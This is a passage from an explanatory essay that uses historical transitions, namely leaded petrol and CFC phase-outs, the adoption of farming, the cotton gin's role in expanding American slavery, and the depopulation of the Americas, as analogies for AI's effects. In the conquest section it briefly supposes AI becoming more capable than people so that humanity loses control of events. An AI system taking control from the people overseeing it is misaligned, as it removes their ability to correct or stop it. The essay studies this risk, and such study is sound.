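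| Visibility of harm | A hole that satellites could map | Factory deaths, then a slight loss nobody noticed | Heat and floods that also have natural causes |
| Cost of stopping | Low | Low | High, but falling |

Three cases are too few to measure how much each explanation matters, but the history of lead makes some of them look weaker. Engineers in the 1920s knew that alcohol also prevented engine knock, and refiners later found other ways to improve fuel. One company dominated the American business, and stopping was cheap. If cheap substitutes and few producers were enough, lead should have been the easiest of the three pollutants to end.

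Having one dominant producer may have caused some of the delay. A single company is easy to regulate, but it can also pay for most of the research and employ most of the experts. University scientists warned about CFCs, and public agencies had their own instruments in Antarctica and in orbit, so DuPont could dispute the evidence but not control it. DuPont also had other chemicals to sell in place of CFCs, whereas Ethyl depended on lead.

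Visible harm helped prompt action, but the action did not always address the right problem. The workers' deaths in 1924 were front-page news, and companies responded by making the factories safer, which did nothing for children breathing exhaust. The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, so an alarming theory was enough to prompt some action. The hole probably mattered more in turning national restrictions into a worldwide treaty.

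Cost seems the best explanation for why carbon dioxide has been harder to cut. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and a country that gives them up pays the full cost while sharing the benefit with everyone else. For CFCs, by contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country joined in. Most of the estimated benefit came from avoiding skin cancer deaths, many of them far in the future, so the exact figure is doubtful, but it was far larger than the cost. Solar power is now around 90% cheaper than in 2010, which is bringing the economics of cutting carbon dioxide closer to those of cutting CFCs.

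Cost alone cannot explain how quickly a pollutant is phased out, since lead was cheap to remove but stayed in petrol for decades. Phasing out lead and ozone-depleting chemicals also required people outside the industry who could measure the harm, and governments willing to act on the findings. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* adds two features of the Montreal Protocol to the usual explanations: money for poorer countries and rules that members could tighten as they learned more.

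How long the harm from delay lasts depends on whether it comes from a pollutant's current emissions (a flow) or from the amount that has built up over time (a stock). Fifty years of inaction on leaded petrol injured children throughout that period, but children born after the phase-out grew up with far less lead in their blood. Another fifty years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate would add about 0.9 °C of warming, and children born after emissions stopped would still live with all of it.

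## The adoption of farming: a change that could not be undone

Farming became hard to reverse because the population had grown, much as global warming is hard to reverse because greenhouse gases have built up. Wild plants and animals could not have fed everyone who lived on farmed food, so most people would have starved if they had returned to foraging (hunting and gathering).

The first farmers were probably somewhat less healthy than the foragers before them, but the evidence for this is weaker than the geographer Jared Diamond implied when he titled a 1987 essay "The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race." There is much stronger evidence that the farmers' descendants could not go back to foraging.

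### A change that took thousands of years

Farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean to the Persian Gulf. It also began independently in other places, including China and Mexico, for a total of at least six to ten separate origins, according to *Spread of the cycles*.

The adoption of farming took many generations. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* notes that the Natufians, who lived near the eastern Mediterranean before farming, already had permanent settlements and stores of food. People in the Fertile Crescent had domesticated wheat, barley, sheep and goats by 7500 BC, but these came into general use only about a thousand years later (Allen 2025, *The Third Check*). In the Indian subcontinent, about 4,500 years passed between the earliest known crops and the time when farming became the main source of food in the north, according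 to *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India*.

### Height, teeth, infection and work

Adult height is a clue to childhood health, as it was for the British army recruits. Several studies of bones found that early farmers in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were about 10 cm shorter than the foragers before them. But migrants brought farming to most of Europe, and they may have been shorter for genetic reasons.

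To separate the two causes, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, combined bone measurements and DNA from the same 167 Europeans, who lived between 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They predicted each person's height from gene variants linked to height in modern Europeans, and compared it with the height estimated from the bones. In the table, P is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.

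| Farmers of the Neolithic (the first farming period) compared with | Allowing for height genes | Also allowing for overall ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier foragers | 3.8 cm shorter (P = 0.04) | 2.8 cm shorter (P = 0.12) |
| People of the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages | 2.2 cm shorter (P = 0.07) | 0.4 cm shorter (P = 0.74) |

The adjustment for ancestry probably removes too much, because it overlaps with the adjustment for height genes. But adjusting for height genes alone may remove too little, since they explained only 8% of the variation in height. The sample also includes only 23 people from before farming. Marciniak and colleagues acknowledge that a larger comparison, of 1,159 skeletons with DNA from 1,071 people, found no drop in height when farming reached Europe. A loss of 3 or 4 cm is therefore plausible but not certain.

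Any loss was also slow to reverse. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from central and south-east Europe, describes impaired growth followed by "6000 years of gradual recovery".

Teeth show a clearer difference. In 1979 the anthropologist Christy Turner compared many populations and found decay in an average of 1.7% of foragers' teeth and 8.6% of farmers'. George Armelagos and colleagues found that bone damage from infection became about three times as common at Dickson Mounds in Illinois after people there came to rely on maize around AD 1150. Theya Molleson found damaged toes, knees and lower backs, mostly in women, at Abu Hureyra, an early farming village in Syria. She attributed the damage to long hours of kneeling to grind grain.

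In the skeletons Marciniak and colleagues studied, signs of stress in childhood were still common in the Bronze Age, when average height had already recovered. They found at least one of three signs (porous skull bones, porous eye sockets and defects in tooth enamel) in 14 of 18 Neolithic people and 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age.

### The osteological paradox

In 1992 James Wood and colleagues warned that skeletons can make a healthy population look sick, a problem they named the osteological paradox. One reason is that frail people make up a larger share of a cemetery than they did of the living population. As *Sex Differences in Frailty in Milan Over the Last 2000 Years* explains, the frailest people of any age are the most likely to die at that age.

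Another reason is that most diseases take months or years to mark a bone. Suppose an infection kills people in one village within a week, while people in another village live with it for ten years. Only the second group's skeletons would be scarred, so an archaeologist might conclude that the second village was sicker, although its people survived far longer. More damaged bones among farmers could therefore mean more disease, or better survival with it.

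Average age at death is misleading too, because it depends on the number of births. Early farming populations were growing, so they had many children, and a larger share of their dead would have been children even if each child's chance of surviving had not changed.

Height avoids some of these problems but has its own. If more sickly children live to become short adults, average height falls while survival improves. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* raises the possibility that women in the central Mediterranean were shorter because their bodies diverted energy from growth to having more children. Some decline in health still seems the most likely explanation, because early farmers also ate a narrower diet and lived closer together, but nobody can measure it from bones alone.

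### Food for an hour's work

Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated that farming produced less food per hour of work than foraging, so higher productivity probably does not explain why people accepted worse health. He used data on recent foragers and on farmers who worked with hand tools, counted the time spent husking and grinding grain, and deducted seed and storage losses. Crops yielded an average of 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work, and wild foods 1,662. Adjusting for the risk of depending on a few crops and the wait for a harvest reduced the figures to 951 and 1,628.

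Most of the biases in these data favour farming. Recent farmers have metal tools and grow crops that their ancestors improved over thousands of years. Farmers also pushed foragers off the best land long ago. Bowles's result therefore probably understates the advantage of foraging in a rich environment.

Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues found the opposite in *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* (2021), which compared 14 foraging societies with 22 that grew crops on a small scale. Both groups worked a little over four hours a day, but the growers obtained 2,162 kilocalories per hour and the foragers 729. This difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and some foragers did better than some growers.

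The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of more than two for both ways of life, so the answer depends on which peoples and foods a researcher includes. Bowles's comparison is closer to the situation of the first cereal farmers, because he tries to account for how modern conditions differ from ancient ones. But the results from Kraft and colleagues make it hard to argue that farming was always the worse choice. It may have yielded good returns where people had used up the best wild food.

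Evidence on working hours is mixed as well. Agta people in the Philippines who have taken up farming work about ten hours a week longer than their foraging neighbours, according to climatechange.ie's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers*. But research by Rahul Bhui and colleagues, which MIT Sloan describes, found that even the least commercial peoples generally worked harder than claimed by the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who had made foragers famous for their leisure. Some influential earlier studies had left out housework and preparing food.

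### How the way back closed

A family could sensibly start farming even if foraging was better on average. It would first give up its least rewarding foraging, such as a long search for scarce roots, and a small garden only had to produce more than that. Bowles thinks this explains why people began to farm, but not why they came to depend on it. For that he looks to population and war. The process could have gone like this:

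1. Farming produced more food from each square kilometre, even where it produced less for each hour of work.
2. The population grew. Settled parents did not have to carry small children from camp to camp, so they could have them closer together.
3. Fields replaced the land where wild food grew, hunters killed much of the remaining game, and fewer people learned how to live from the wild.
4. Farmers came to outnumber foragers and took more of their land, so a group that wanted to return had nowhere to go.

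Suppose a valley of 1,000 square kilometres can support either 100 foragers or 5,000 farmers, which is 0.1 or 5 people per square kilometre. These densities are only illustrative. The valley starts with 100 foragers, who take up farming, and the population then grows by 0.1% a year.

| Years after farming begins | People in the valley | Share that foraging could feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
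| 700 | 200 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 500 | 20% |
| 3,900 | 5,000 | 2% |

Each generation is only about 2.5% larger than the last, so nobody would notice a point of no return. For the first few centuries people could still go back to foraging, perhaps after a run of bad harvests, if a few of them moved to the next valley. Some historical groups did go back, such as the Cheyenne, who left their farming villages in the eighteenth century to hunt bison on horseback. They could do this because there were enough bison to feed their small population.

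If the valley's 5,000 people returned to foraging after 3,900 years, the land could feed only 100 of them. The other 4,900 would have to die or move to valleys that other farmers had already filled. In principle they could avoid mass death by having fewer children. But if the population shrank as slowly as it had grown, this would take another 3,900 years, and more populous neighbours could seize the land at any point. The world's population has grown by an even larger factor. Most estimates of its size when farming began are below 10 million, about one person for every 800 now alive.

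The extra food did not leave later generations better fed, at least in the model that Allen takes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who wrote about population in 1798. Each additional person produces less than the one before, because the best land is already in use. A simple illustrative version is

food per person = A / √P

where A measures how good the farming methods are and P is the population. If s is the amount of food per person at which births equal deaths, the population settles at

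P = (A / s)²

Suppose a better plough doubles A. Food per person doubles at first, so more children survive, and the population grows until it is four times as large and everyone is back at s, which Allen puts at about 2,100 kilocalories a day. Weisdorf, in *Why did the First Farmers Toil?*, calls the outcome an "irreversible trap", in which farmers worked harder for their food than their foraging ancestors had. The claim about harder work is open to dispute, but even if farming was easy at first, the population would still have grown too large to return to foraging.

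### Grain, taxes and unequal houses

Farming may also have made it easier for a few people to live off everyone else. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states depended on cereals because a tax collector could see the crop in the field, predict when it would ripen, and measure, carry and store it. Root crops such as cassava are much harder to take, since farmers can leave them in the ground until they need them, and they rot soon after harvest.

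In *The Origin of the State* (2022), Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali test whether growing cereals led to more hierarchy. Hierarchy could also have led to cereal farming, if rulers demanded cereals, so they used differences in how well the land suited cereals compared with roots. They found that growing cereals did lead to more hierarchy, while more productive land did not have a similar effect. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls productive root crops "a curse of plenty" because they prevented states from emerging, though people who avoided taxes as a result might not have seen this as a curse.

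Cereals did not quickly produce states, however. By Allen's dates, about 4,500 years passed between the domestication of crops in the Fertile Crescent and the rise of Uruk in southern Mesopotamia, which he considers the first undoubted city-state.

Archaeologists have recently compared house sizes to measure how equal the intervening societies were. *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) reports a Gini coefficient for each of 1,173 sites, based on 47,019 houses. The coefficient is close to 0 if all houses are the same size and close to 1 if a few are vastly larger than the rest. Small settlements outside any larger network typically had a coefficient just under 0.25, both before and after farming. Lasting inequality usually appeared more than a thousand years after farming became common.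 It grew mainly in large settlements at the top of a network, and where land rather than labour had become scarce.

Farming made great inequality possible, but many farmers lived without much of it for a hundred generations. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) compares house sizes in the 2,000 years before and after farming became common and finds no robust rise in inequality. In some regions, such as the Andes, there was too little data to tell. House sizes probably understate differences in wealth, and they cannot show how people treated one another inside a house. Some inequality is older than farming. *The economics of early inequality* (Dow and Reed, 2023) traces it to settled foragers who used force to keep outsiders away from the best places.

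### Ten thousand years of misery?

The evidence does not support the popular claim that farming brought ten thousand years of misery before industry and medicine made it enormously beneficial. In Europe average height recovered thousands of years before industry, and many early villages were fairly equal. Foragers also had hard lives. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson estimated in 2013 that nearly half of all children died before growing up, both among recent foragers and in farming societies before modern medicine.

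Most farmers stayed poor for a very long time. Until the last two centuries, better methods mostly led to more people or richer landlords. Then output began to grow faster than the population, and parents began to have fewer children. By the Population Reference Bureau's rough estimates, well over half of all the people ever born lived between the start of farming and the industrial revolution. The harm from the change to farming fell on them, while most of the benefit went to other people.

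Industry and modern medicine needed farms to feed the towns where people developed them, but farming did not guarantee that either would ever arrive. The benefit they brought was therefore not simply the end of a long adjustment to farming.

The poverty that lasted ten thousand years, or about 400 generations, fits the definition of transition disruption, because it could in principle end, and in many places it did. But calling a harm transitional gives no comfort to the people living through it if it can last that long. For the term to be useful, at least some of the people harmed, or their children, should be able to expect relief, and that relief should come from adapting to the change rather than from another revolution thousands of years later.

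The harm to the handloom weavers is near the limit of what can be called transitional, since many of them died before wages rose but their grandchildren gained. The loss of height among early farmers lasted far too long to count, even if better farming eventually reversed it. The poverty of farmers also lasted too long, and farming itself did not end it. A farmer near Uruk in 3000 BC was already 4,500 years into the change, and the industrial revolution was still more than 4,700 years away. No exact number of years separates a transition from a permanent condition, so anyone who calls a harm transitional, whether from farming or AI, should say how many lifetimes they mean.

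## The cotton gin and the expansion of American slavery

American slavery was hard to end because the people who profited from it used their money, votes and the law to protect it, whereas farming became irreversible without anyone planning it. In the early 1790s some Americans expected slavery to fade away. By 1860 slaveholders owned about 4 million people, and it took the deadliest war in the country's history to free them.

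### Why a labour-saving machine increased the demand for labour

Long-staple cotton has smooth seeds that separate easily from the fibres, but in the United States it grew well only near the coast of South Carolina and Georgia. Short-staple cotton grows across most of the South, but its fibres cling to sticky green seeds. By the usual estimate, a person needed a day to clean one pound of it by hand. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a gin in which wire teeth on a turning cylinder pulled the fibres through slots too narrow for the seeds. He told his father that one man and a horse could now clean more cotton than fifty men with the old machines.

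Suppose one worker can grow and pick enough cotton for 600 pounds of cleaned fiber in 300 days. Cleaning it by hand takes another 600 days, so the whole crop takes 900 days of work. With a gin that cleans 50 pounds a day, cleaning takes 12 days and the whole crop takes 312. Each day of work then produces almost three times as much cotton.

Nearly all the work that remained was planting, hoeing and picking, which no machine could yet do, and British mills kept buying cotton. The gin therefore made field workers more valuable, as cheap yarn had once done for handloom weavers. Weavers could charge more for their work, but enslaved people could not, so the gain went to their owners and raised the price of enslaved people. In Georgia, a healthy young field worker sold for about $450 in 1800 and $1,800 in 1860, according to the historian Ulrich Phillips.

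Cotton had a similar effect in Egypt when the American Civil War cut off the South's exports in the 1860s. Egyptian growers quadrupled their output, and the economist Mohamed Saleh found that landowners brought in enslaved people from Sudan to work on farms, where slavery had previously been very rare. He attributes this to a shortage of local labour for the expanding cotton crop.

### Growth and forced migration

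| Year | Enslaved people | Cotton crop (500-pound bales) |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 698,000 | 3,000 |
| 1800 | 894,000 | 73,000 |
| 1820 | 1,538,000 | 334,000 |
| 1840 | 2,487,000 | 1,346,000 |
| 1860 | 3,954,000 | 3,837,000 |

In this older series, the cotton crop grew about fifty-fold between 1800 and 1860. *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010) puts the increase at sixty-fold. The enslaved population grew only about four-and-a-half-fold, so most of the extra cotton came from enslavers moving people out of other crops and onto better land, and making them pick more.

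Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, and cotton planters then got most of their workers from the older slave states. Owners and traders forced about a million people to move south and west before the Civil War. *Jim Crow and Black Economic Progress after Slavery* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2024) cites research suggesting that about half moved with their owners and half were sold through the slave trade. The share of enslaved Americans living in the Lower South, the states from South Carolina to Texas, rose from about a fifth in 1790 to about three-fifths in 1860.

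Owners who moved usually took everyone they owned, but this could still separate a husband and wife with different owners. Traders bought people one at a time and mostly wanted young adults. Historians estimate that such sales broke up between a fifth and a third of first marriages in the states that supplied the trade.

### Would slavery have declined without the gin?

In the traditional account, slavery was dying out until Whitney's cotton gin revived it. Tobacco had worn out much of the soil in Virginia and Maryland. By 1804 every northern state had abolished slavery or passed a law to end it gradually. Althoff and Reichardt describe a wave of releases in the Upper South between 1783 and 1793, mostly by owners who opposed slavery and freed everyone they held. Later owners chose more selectively whom to free, and used freedom as a reward for obedience.

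Population figures give no sign that slavery was dying out. The number of Black Americans, most of them enslaved, grew from about 460,000 in 1770 to 757,000 in 1790, or 2.5% a year, and the enslaved population grew at the same rate from 1790 to 1860. But this growth mostly reflects births, so it is weak evidence of how much owners wanted to keep the people they held. The rise in the price of enslaved people is better evidence that cotton mattered. A Virginian with more workers than his tobacco fields needed could now sell some of them to a cotton planter, so freeing them meant giving up much more money.

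Without Whitney, the cotton boom would probably still have come, only a little later. Southerners already used roller gins, rivals were selling improved versions of his machine within a few years, and mill owners would have rewarded anyone who found a faster way to clean cotton.

Olmstead and Rhode credit much of the boom to better plants. In earlier work they found that the amount an average worker picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, which they attributed largely to new varieties that were easier to pick. The historian Edward Baptist attributes the rise to torture by overseers, who kept raising quotas and whipped people who missed them. The two explanations are compatible, because better plants would have let overseers demand more. The government also kept acquiring new land for cotton, much of it by driving out Native Americans.

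Historians also disagree about whether cotton growing needed slavery. The economic historian Gavin Wright, quoted by the free-market research institute AIER, calls slavery a "pre-existing condition", meaning that early growers used enslaved workers because they already owned them and wanted a crop to replace tobacco and indigo. Francis (2021) argues in *King Cotton, the Munificent Slavery and (Under)development in the United States, 1789-1865* that cotton paid too little to attract independent farmers, so there would have been no boom without slavery.

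By 1880 the South was growing more cotton than in 1860, which supports Wright. But many of the growers were freed people with no land and few other ways to earn a living, so the larger crop does not show that workers with better options would have grown as much. The gin, or some similar machine, made it profitable to grow cotton across the South. It led to more slavery because the law still allowed people to own workers.

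### How slaveholders protected slavery

The 4 million people enslaved in 1860 were worth more than $3 billion to their owners, at an average price of about $800 each. That was more than the value of all the country's railways and factories, and about fifty times what the federal government spent in a year. Britain had ended slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s by paying owners £20 million, about 40% of its annual budget. An American buyout on similar terms would have cost far more, and each rise in the price of cotton made it more expensive.

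Slaveholders also borrowed against the people they owned. In 2005 JPMorgan Chase disclosed that two Louisiana banks that later became part of it had accepted about 13,000 enslaved people as collateral, and had taken ownership of about 1,250 of them when borrowers defaulted. Abolition would have eliminated the collateral for such loans, so lenders had reason to oppose it too.

The US Constitution gave slaveholding states more political power by counting three-fifths of their enslaved people, who could not vote, when allotting House seats and electoral votes. After the 1850 census, the slave states had 90 of the 234 House seats. They would have had about 76 if only free people had been counted. Slaveholders were president for about two-thirds of the years before the Civil War. Cotton also helped fund the government. By Francis's account, the government taxed the imports that cotton exports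 paid for and used the money to acquire more territory.

Slaveholders used this power to close off ways of ending slavery. From 1806 Virginia required newly freed people to leave the state within a year, which discouraged owners from freeing anyone. Between 1836 and 1844 the House refused to discuss petitions against slavery. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not keep slavery out of new territories. Abolishing slavery nationwide would have taken a constitutional amendment approved by three-quarters of the states, so the 15 slave states could have blocked one until there were 60 states. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently protected slavery from federal interference, but too few states ratified it.

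### Abolition through war

Slaveholders made abolition possible by seceding. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 promising to stop slavery from spreading, but not to end it where it existed. Eleven slave states then left the Union, and most of their senators and representatives left Congress. About 180,000 Black men, many of whom had escaped slavery, served in the Union army. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in December 1865.

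The traditional count of military deaths in the Civil War is 620,000. In 2011 the historian J. David Hacker used census data to estimate about 750,000, and a 2024 study based on fuller census records put the figure at about 698,000, or one American in 45. These figures leave out most civilians, including thousands of freed people who died of disease in refugee camps.

Claudia Goldin and Frank Lewis estimated that the Civil War cost $6.6 billion in 1860 prices, about twice the market value of all enslaved people. In principle, buying their freedom would have been much cheaper. But slaveholders did not want to sell. When Lincoln offered compensation to the slave states that had stayed in the Union, they refused, even though the war was already under way.

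### Separating slavery from Jim Crow

For twelve years after the war, the Union army occupied the South. New schools opened, Black men voted in large numbers, and some won public office. The army left in 1877, and southern states then built up Jim Crow, a system that segregated schools, kept Black people from voting and restricted where they could work. It lasted until the 1960s.

Althoff and Reichardt tried to determine how much of the later disadvantage came from slavery itself and how much from Jim Crow. The 1850 and 1860 censuses recorded individual details for Black people only if they were free, so a family with an ancestor in those records had gained its freedom before the war. They linked census entries from father to son and compared about 9,000 male descendants of these families with about 156,000 descendants of people who were enslaved until the war.

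In 1940, descendants of those freed by the war had 1.6 fewer years of schooling than descendants of those free before it, in a sample that averaged six years. They also earned $146 less a year, in a sample that averaged $381. Althoff and Reichardt traced the gap to the present using surnames such as "Freedman", which appeared among Black families only after the war. Credit records from 2023 suggest that descendants of those freed by the war have about $11,600 less in disposable income, though both income and race were predicted by a credit bureau's model.

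The gap in 1940 almost vanished when Althoff and Reichardt compared families whose ancestors came from the same state. Longer enslavement had made families more likely to end up in the Lower South, where Jim Crow was harshest. To test whether law, rather than soil or climate, was responsible, they compared families freed on either side of a state border. By 1940, families freed in Louisiana had 1.2 fewer years of schooling than those freed a few miles away in Texas. Such gaps appeared only after Jim Crow began, were larger where the two states' regimes differed more, and did not appear among white families. About a third of the Jim Crow laws the researchers collected concerned education.

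This is strong evidence that slavery's economic effects could have faded much sooner. Within 30 years, white families who had no measurable wealth or education in 1870 had nearly caught up with other white families in literacy. But the study does not measure slavery's full effect, because it compares two groups of Black Americans, nearly all of whom had enslaved ancestors and all of whom faced discrimination. The harm done by Jim Crow also depended on slavery, which had placed most Black families in the states that treated them worst. The cotton boom therefore continued to harm families after abolition, because owners and traders had taken their ancestors to those states.

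### The African regions that lost the most people

The slave trades may also have done lasting harm to the societies from which traders took people. The trades began centuries before the gin, and most of the people taken never went to the United States. Nathan Nunn's *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008) estimates how many people each modern African country lost to the trades between 1400 and 1900. In that period, traders took about 12 million people across the Atlantic and 6 million across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean.

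Shipping records show which ports people left from, but many had come from further inland. Nunn therefore used sale registers, church records and other documents that gave the ethnic origins of more than 80,000 people taken across the Atlantic. For example, if 100,000 people left from a coastal country, and these documents listed four people from that country for every one from the country inland of it, he assigned 80,000 to the coastal country and 20,000 to the inland one.

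Countries that lost more people for their size were poorer in 2000. In one version of the analysis, if the link were entirely causal, a country with the average income of $1,249 per person would have had $1,864 if its losses had been one standard deviation smaller. Nunn also found that the most densely populated places in 1400, which were probably the most prosperous, tended to lose the most. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that poor regions were easier to raid.

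He thinks that raiding left lasting damage by destroying states and setting neighbours against one another. People needed weapons to defend themselves, and often had to sell captives to buy them. In 1526 King Affonso of Kongo complained to Portugal that kidnappers were taking even members of his own family.

### Can maps of past and present mislead?

Nunn's study is one of many that compare places to link modern conditions to events long ago. The economist Morgan Kelly doubts much of this research because neighbouring places resemble each other. If Togo and Benin are both poor and both lost many people to the slave trade, they are not fully independent pieces of evidence. A study of 52 countries may therefore provide much less evidence than it appears to.

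Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, illustrate this with simulations of 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town two unrelated numbers that varied gradually across the map. A standard test should have found a significant link between them in about 5% of the simulations, but it found one in 38%.

In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly had applied basic checks for regional trends to 25 well-known studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. Conley and Kelly went further with 30 studies, removing broad geographical patterns and treating the remaining data as a few large regional blocks. Only two results were still significant at the usual 5% level.

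| Study | Original p-value | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Slave exports and African incomes (Nunn) | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| Slave exports and mistrust in Africa | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Slavery and political attitudes in the American South | 0.013 | 0.20 |

Nunn's result holds up better than this suggests. The correction in the table is cautious, and a less demanding method that passed Conley and Kelly's checks for his data gives 0.09. That is suggestive, but much weaker than his original figure. The study of mistrust does badly under both methods.

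Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result does not show that an effect is absent. The economist Hans-Joachim Voth, who has written several such studies, argues in *Persistence* (2020) that lasting effects are real. He points out that Africans who have moved away are still less trusting if they come from heavily raided areas, which makes local poverty a less likely explanation for their mistrust. This only partly answers Kelly, because the places they came from are still clustered geographically.

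Althoff and Reichardt's border comparisons are less vulnerable to this criticism, because families who lived a few miles apart shared the same regional trends. The criticism still applies to some extent, because the number of state borders is limited. Even so, the evidence that Jim Crow held back the descendants of enslaved Americans is considerably stronger than the evidence that the slave trades explain which African countries are poor today.

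### Locked in or reversed?

American slavery came close to becoming locked in, because abolition depended on a war the Union might have lost. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, so an independent South would probably have done so eventually, but until then more children would have been born into slavery every year.

Abolition was a real reversal for the 4 million people the war freed, but under Jim Crow they lost much of what they had gained. Their descendants have recovered only in part. Black Americans' average wealth is still less than a fifth of white Americans', according to Althoff and Reichardt, though slavery is only one cause of that gap.

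Hacker estimates that about 10 million people were enslaved at some time in what became the United States. Roughly 6 million of them died before abolition, most without ever being free, and nothing could reverse the harm to them. For decades after the Civil War, freed people placed newspaper advertisements asking for news of parents, children and spouses whom traders had taken away, and most never found them.

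## Conquest, extinction and replacement: groups that did not recover

Enslaved Americans eventually had allies with votes and an army. Many other groups caught in major transitions have had no such allies. When historians write that a society adapted, they usually mean the people who held power afterward.

Some researchers expect AI to become more capable than people, in which case humanity as a whole might lose control of events. The nearest precedents are the Indigenous peoples of the Americas after 1492, the large animals that died out as humans spread around the world, and the working horses that engines replaced. In all three cases, decisions about the group's survival passed largely to others. The cases are otherwise very different. Indigenous Americans, unlike the animals, had cities, armies and laws, and they fought, bargained and made alliances.

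### How many people the Americas lost

Nobody counted the population of the Americas before Europeans arrived. *Columbus and COVID-19* (Lovell, 2020) collects estimates for 1492 that range from the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber's 8.4 million to Henry Dobyns's 90 to 113 million. Scholars using much the same documents have estimated the population of Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, at between 60,000 and 8 million. The historian David Henige thinks it is futile to estimate the island's population at all.

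The estimates differ so much partly because researchers often work backwards from later counts of survivors:

original population = survivors ÷ (1 − share lost)

If 6 million people were left, a loss of 85% implies an original population of 40 million, a loss of 90% implies 60 million, and a loss of 95% implies 120 million. A small disagreement about the death rate therefore leads to a large one about the original population. The lowest estimates come from scholars who assumed that early colonial censuses roughly reflected the population before contact, although many people had died before those censuses were taken.

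Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, tried to combine all this work. They gathered 119 published estimates for seven regions and added them together in every possible combination. The median total was 60.5 million people in 1492, with half of the totals between 44.8 and 78.2 million. Subtracting 6 million, the median estimate for 1600, they concluded that 54.5 million people, or 90% of the population, had died. But this figure is the fall in population, which also reflects children who were never born.

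Koch and colleagues included every earlier estimate without judging its quality, so their range measures how much scholars disagree, and the true figure could lie outside it. In *Did Colonialism Cause Global Cooling?*, the historian Dagomar Degroot objects that they relied on dated scholarship and that newer work has found little evidence of epidemics spanning the Americas before the seventeenth century.

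Degroot also doubts the main claim of Koch and colleagues, that forest regrowing on 56 million hectares of abandoned farmland helped to lower the carbon dioxide in the air. He pointed out that one Antarctic ice core showed a sudden drop in carbon dioxide, which a gradual loss of people could hardly explain. King, Bauska and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact*, have since measured another core and found a slow decline from 1516 to 1670. They think a few faulty readings may have produced the sudden drop. A slow decline fits models in which people abandoned a great deal of American farmland, but those models assume about seven hectares per person, while Koch and colleagues assume one. Many people using little land each would leave the same trace in the ice as fewer people using more, so the ice cannot show how many people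 there were.

The collapse itself is not in doubt. For central Mexico, Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah estimated a fall from 25.2 million people in 1518 to 1.1 million in 1605. Their critic Rudolph Zambardino put the starting figure at 5 to 10 million. Even a fall from 5 million to 1.1 million would be a 78% loss, well above the 30 to 50% that Koch and colleagues give for Europe in the Black Death.

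### Disease, violence and slavery

Most historians regard disease as the main cause. Europeans and enslaved Africans brought smallpox, measles, influenza and other infections that nobody in the Americas had met before. Koch and colleagues count at least eight major diseases and note that a new one commonly killed about 30% of a population. If each of eight diseases killed 30% of those still alive, and births did not make up the losses, the share left would be

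0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06

or a loss of 94%. The Black Death was a single disease, which helps to explain why Europe lost a smaller share of its people.

Jones (2003) argues in *Virgin Soils Revisited* that the death rate depended heavily on how people were living, whereas this arithmetic treats it as a property of the germ. Hunger, exhaustion and forced relocation weaken resistance to disease. An Aztec account of the smallpox of 1520 describes people starving in bed because everyone else was too ill to bring them food. Jones thinks it is probably impossible to know how much inherited or acquired immunity contributed on its own.

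Comparing places gives some idea of how much conquest mattered. Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, notes that the Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics, while in Peru civil wars were the main cause of decline in the first twenty years of Spanish rule. He also says the Taíno of the Caribbean were nearly extinct before smallpox reached them in 1518. The Taíno example is less certain, because Lovell cites a report by Columbus that places smallpox on Hispaniola in 1493.

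The number of Native Americans enslaved was similar to some of the larger population estimates for single regions. In ICT's *The Other Slavery*, the historian Andrés Reséndez estimates that between 2.5 and 5 million were slaves at some time between 1492 and 1900, and calls the range very preliminary. W. W. Norton's *The Americas Join the Global Web* gives 2 to 4 million for 1500 to 1800. These are estimates of people enslaved, and nobody knows how many people died as a result. According to *What's in a Name?*, a review of Reséndez's book, traders kidnapped the entire populations of some Caribbean islands.

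California has better records because its catastrophe came later. Its Indigenous population fell from 150,000 to 30,000 between 1846 and 1873, according to USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed between 9,000 and 16,000 people, and probably many more, Newsweek reports. On those figures, direct killing accounted for 8 to 13% of the decline. The rest came from disease, hunger, exposure, forced labour and lost births, most of which settlers helped cause. The decline across the Americas as a whole can't be divided this way, because the causes worked together and few people kept count.

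### Which peoples recovered

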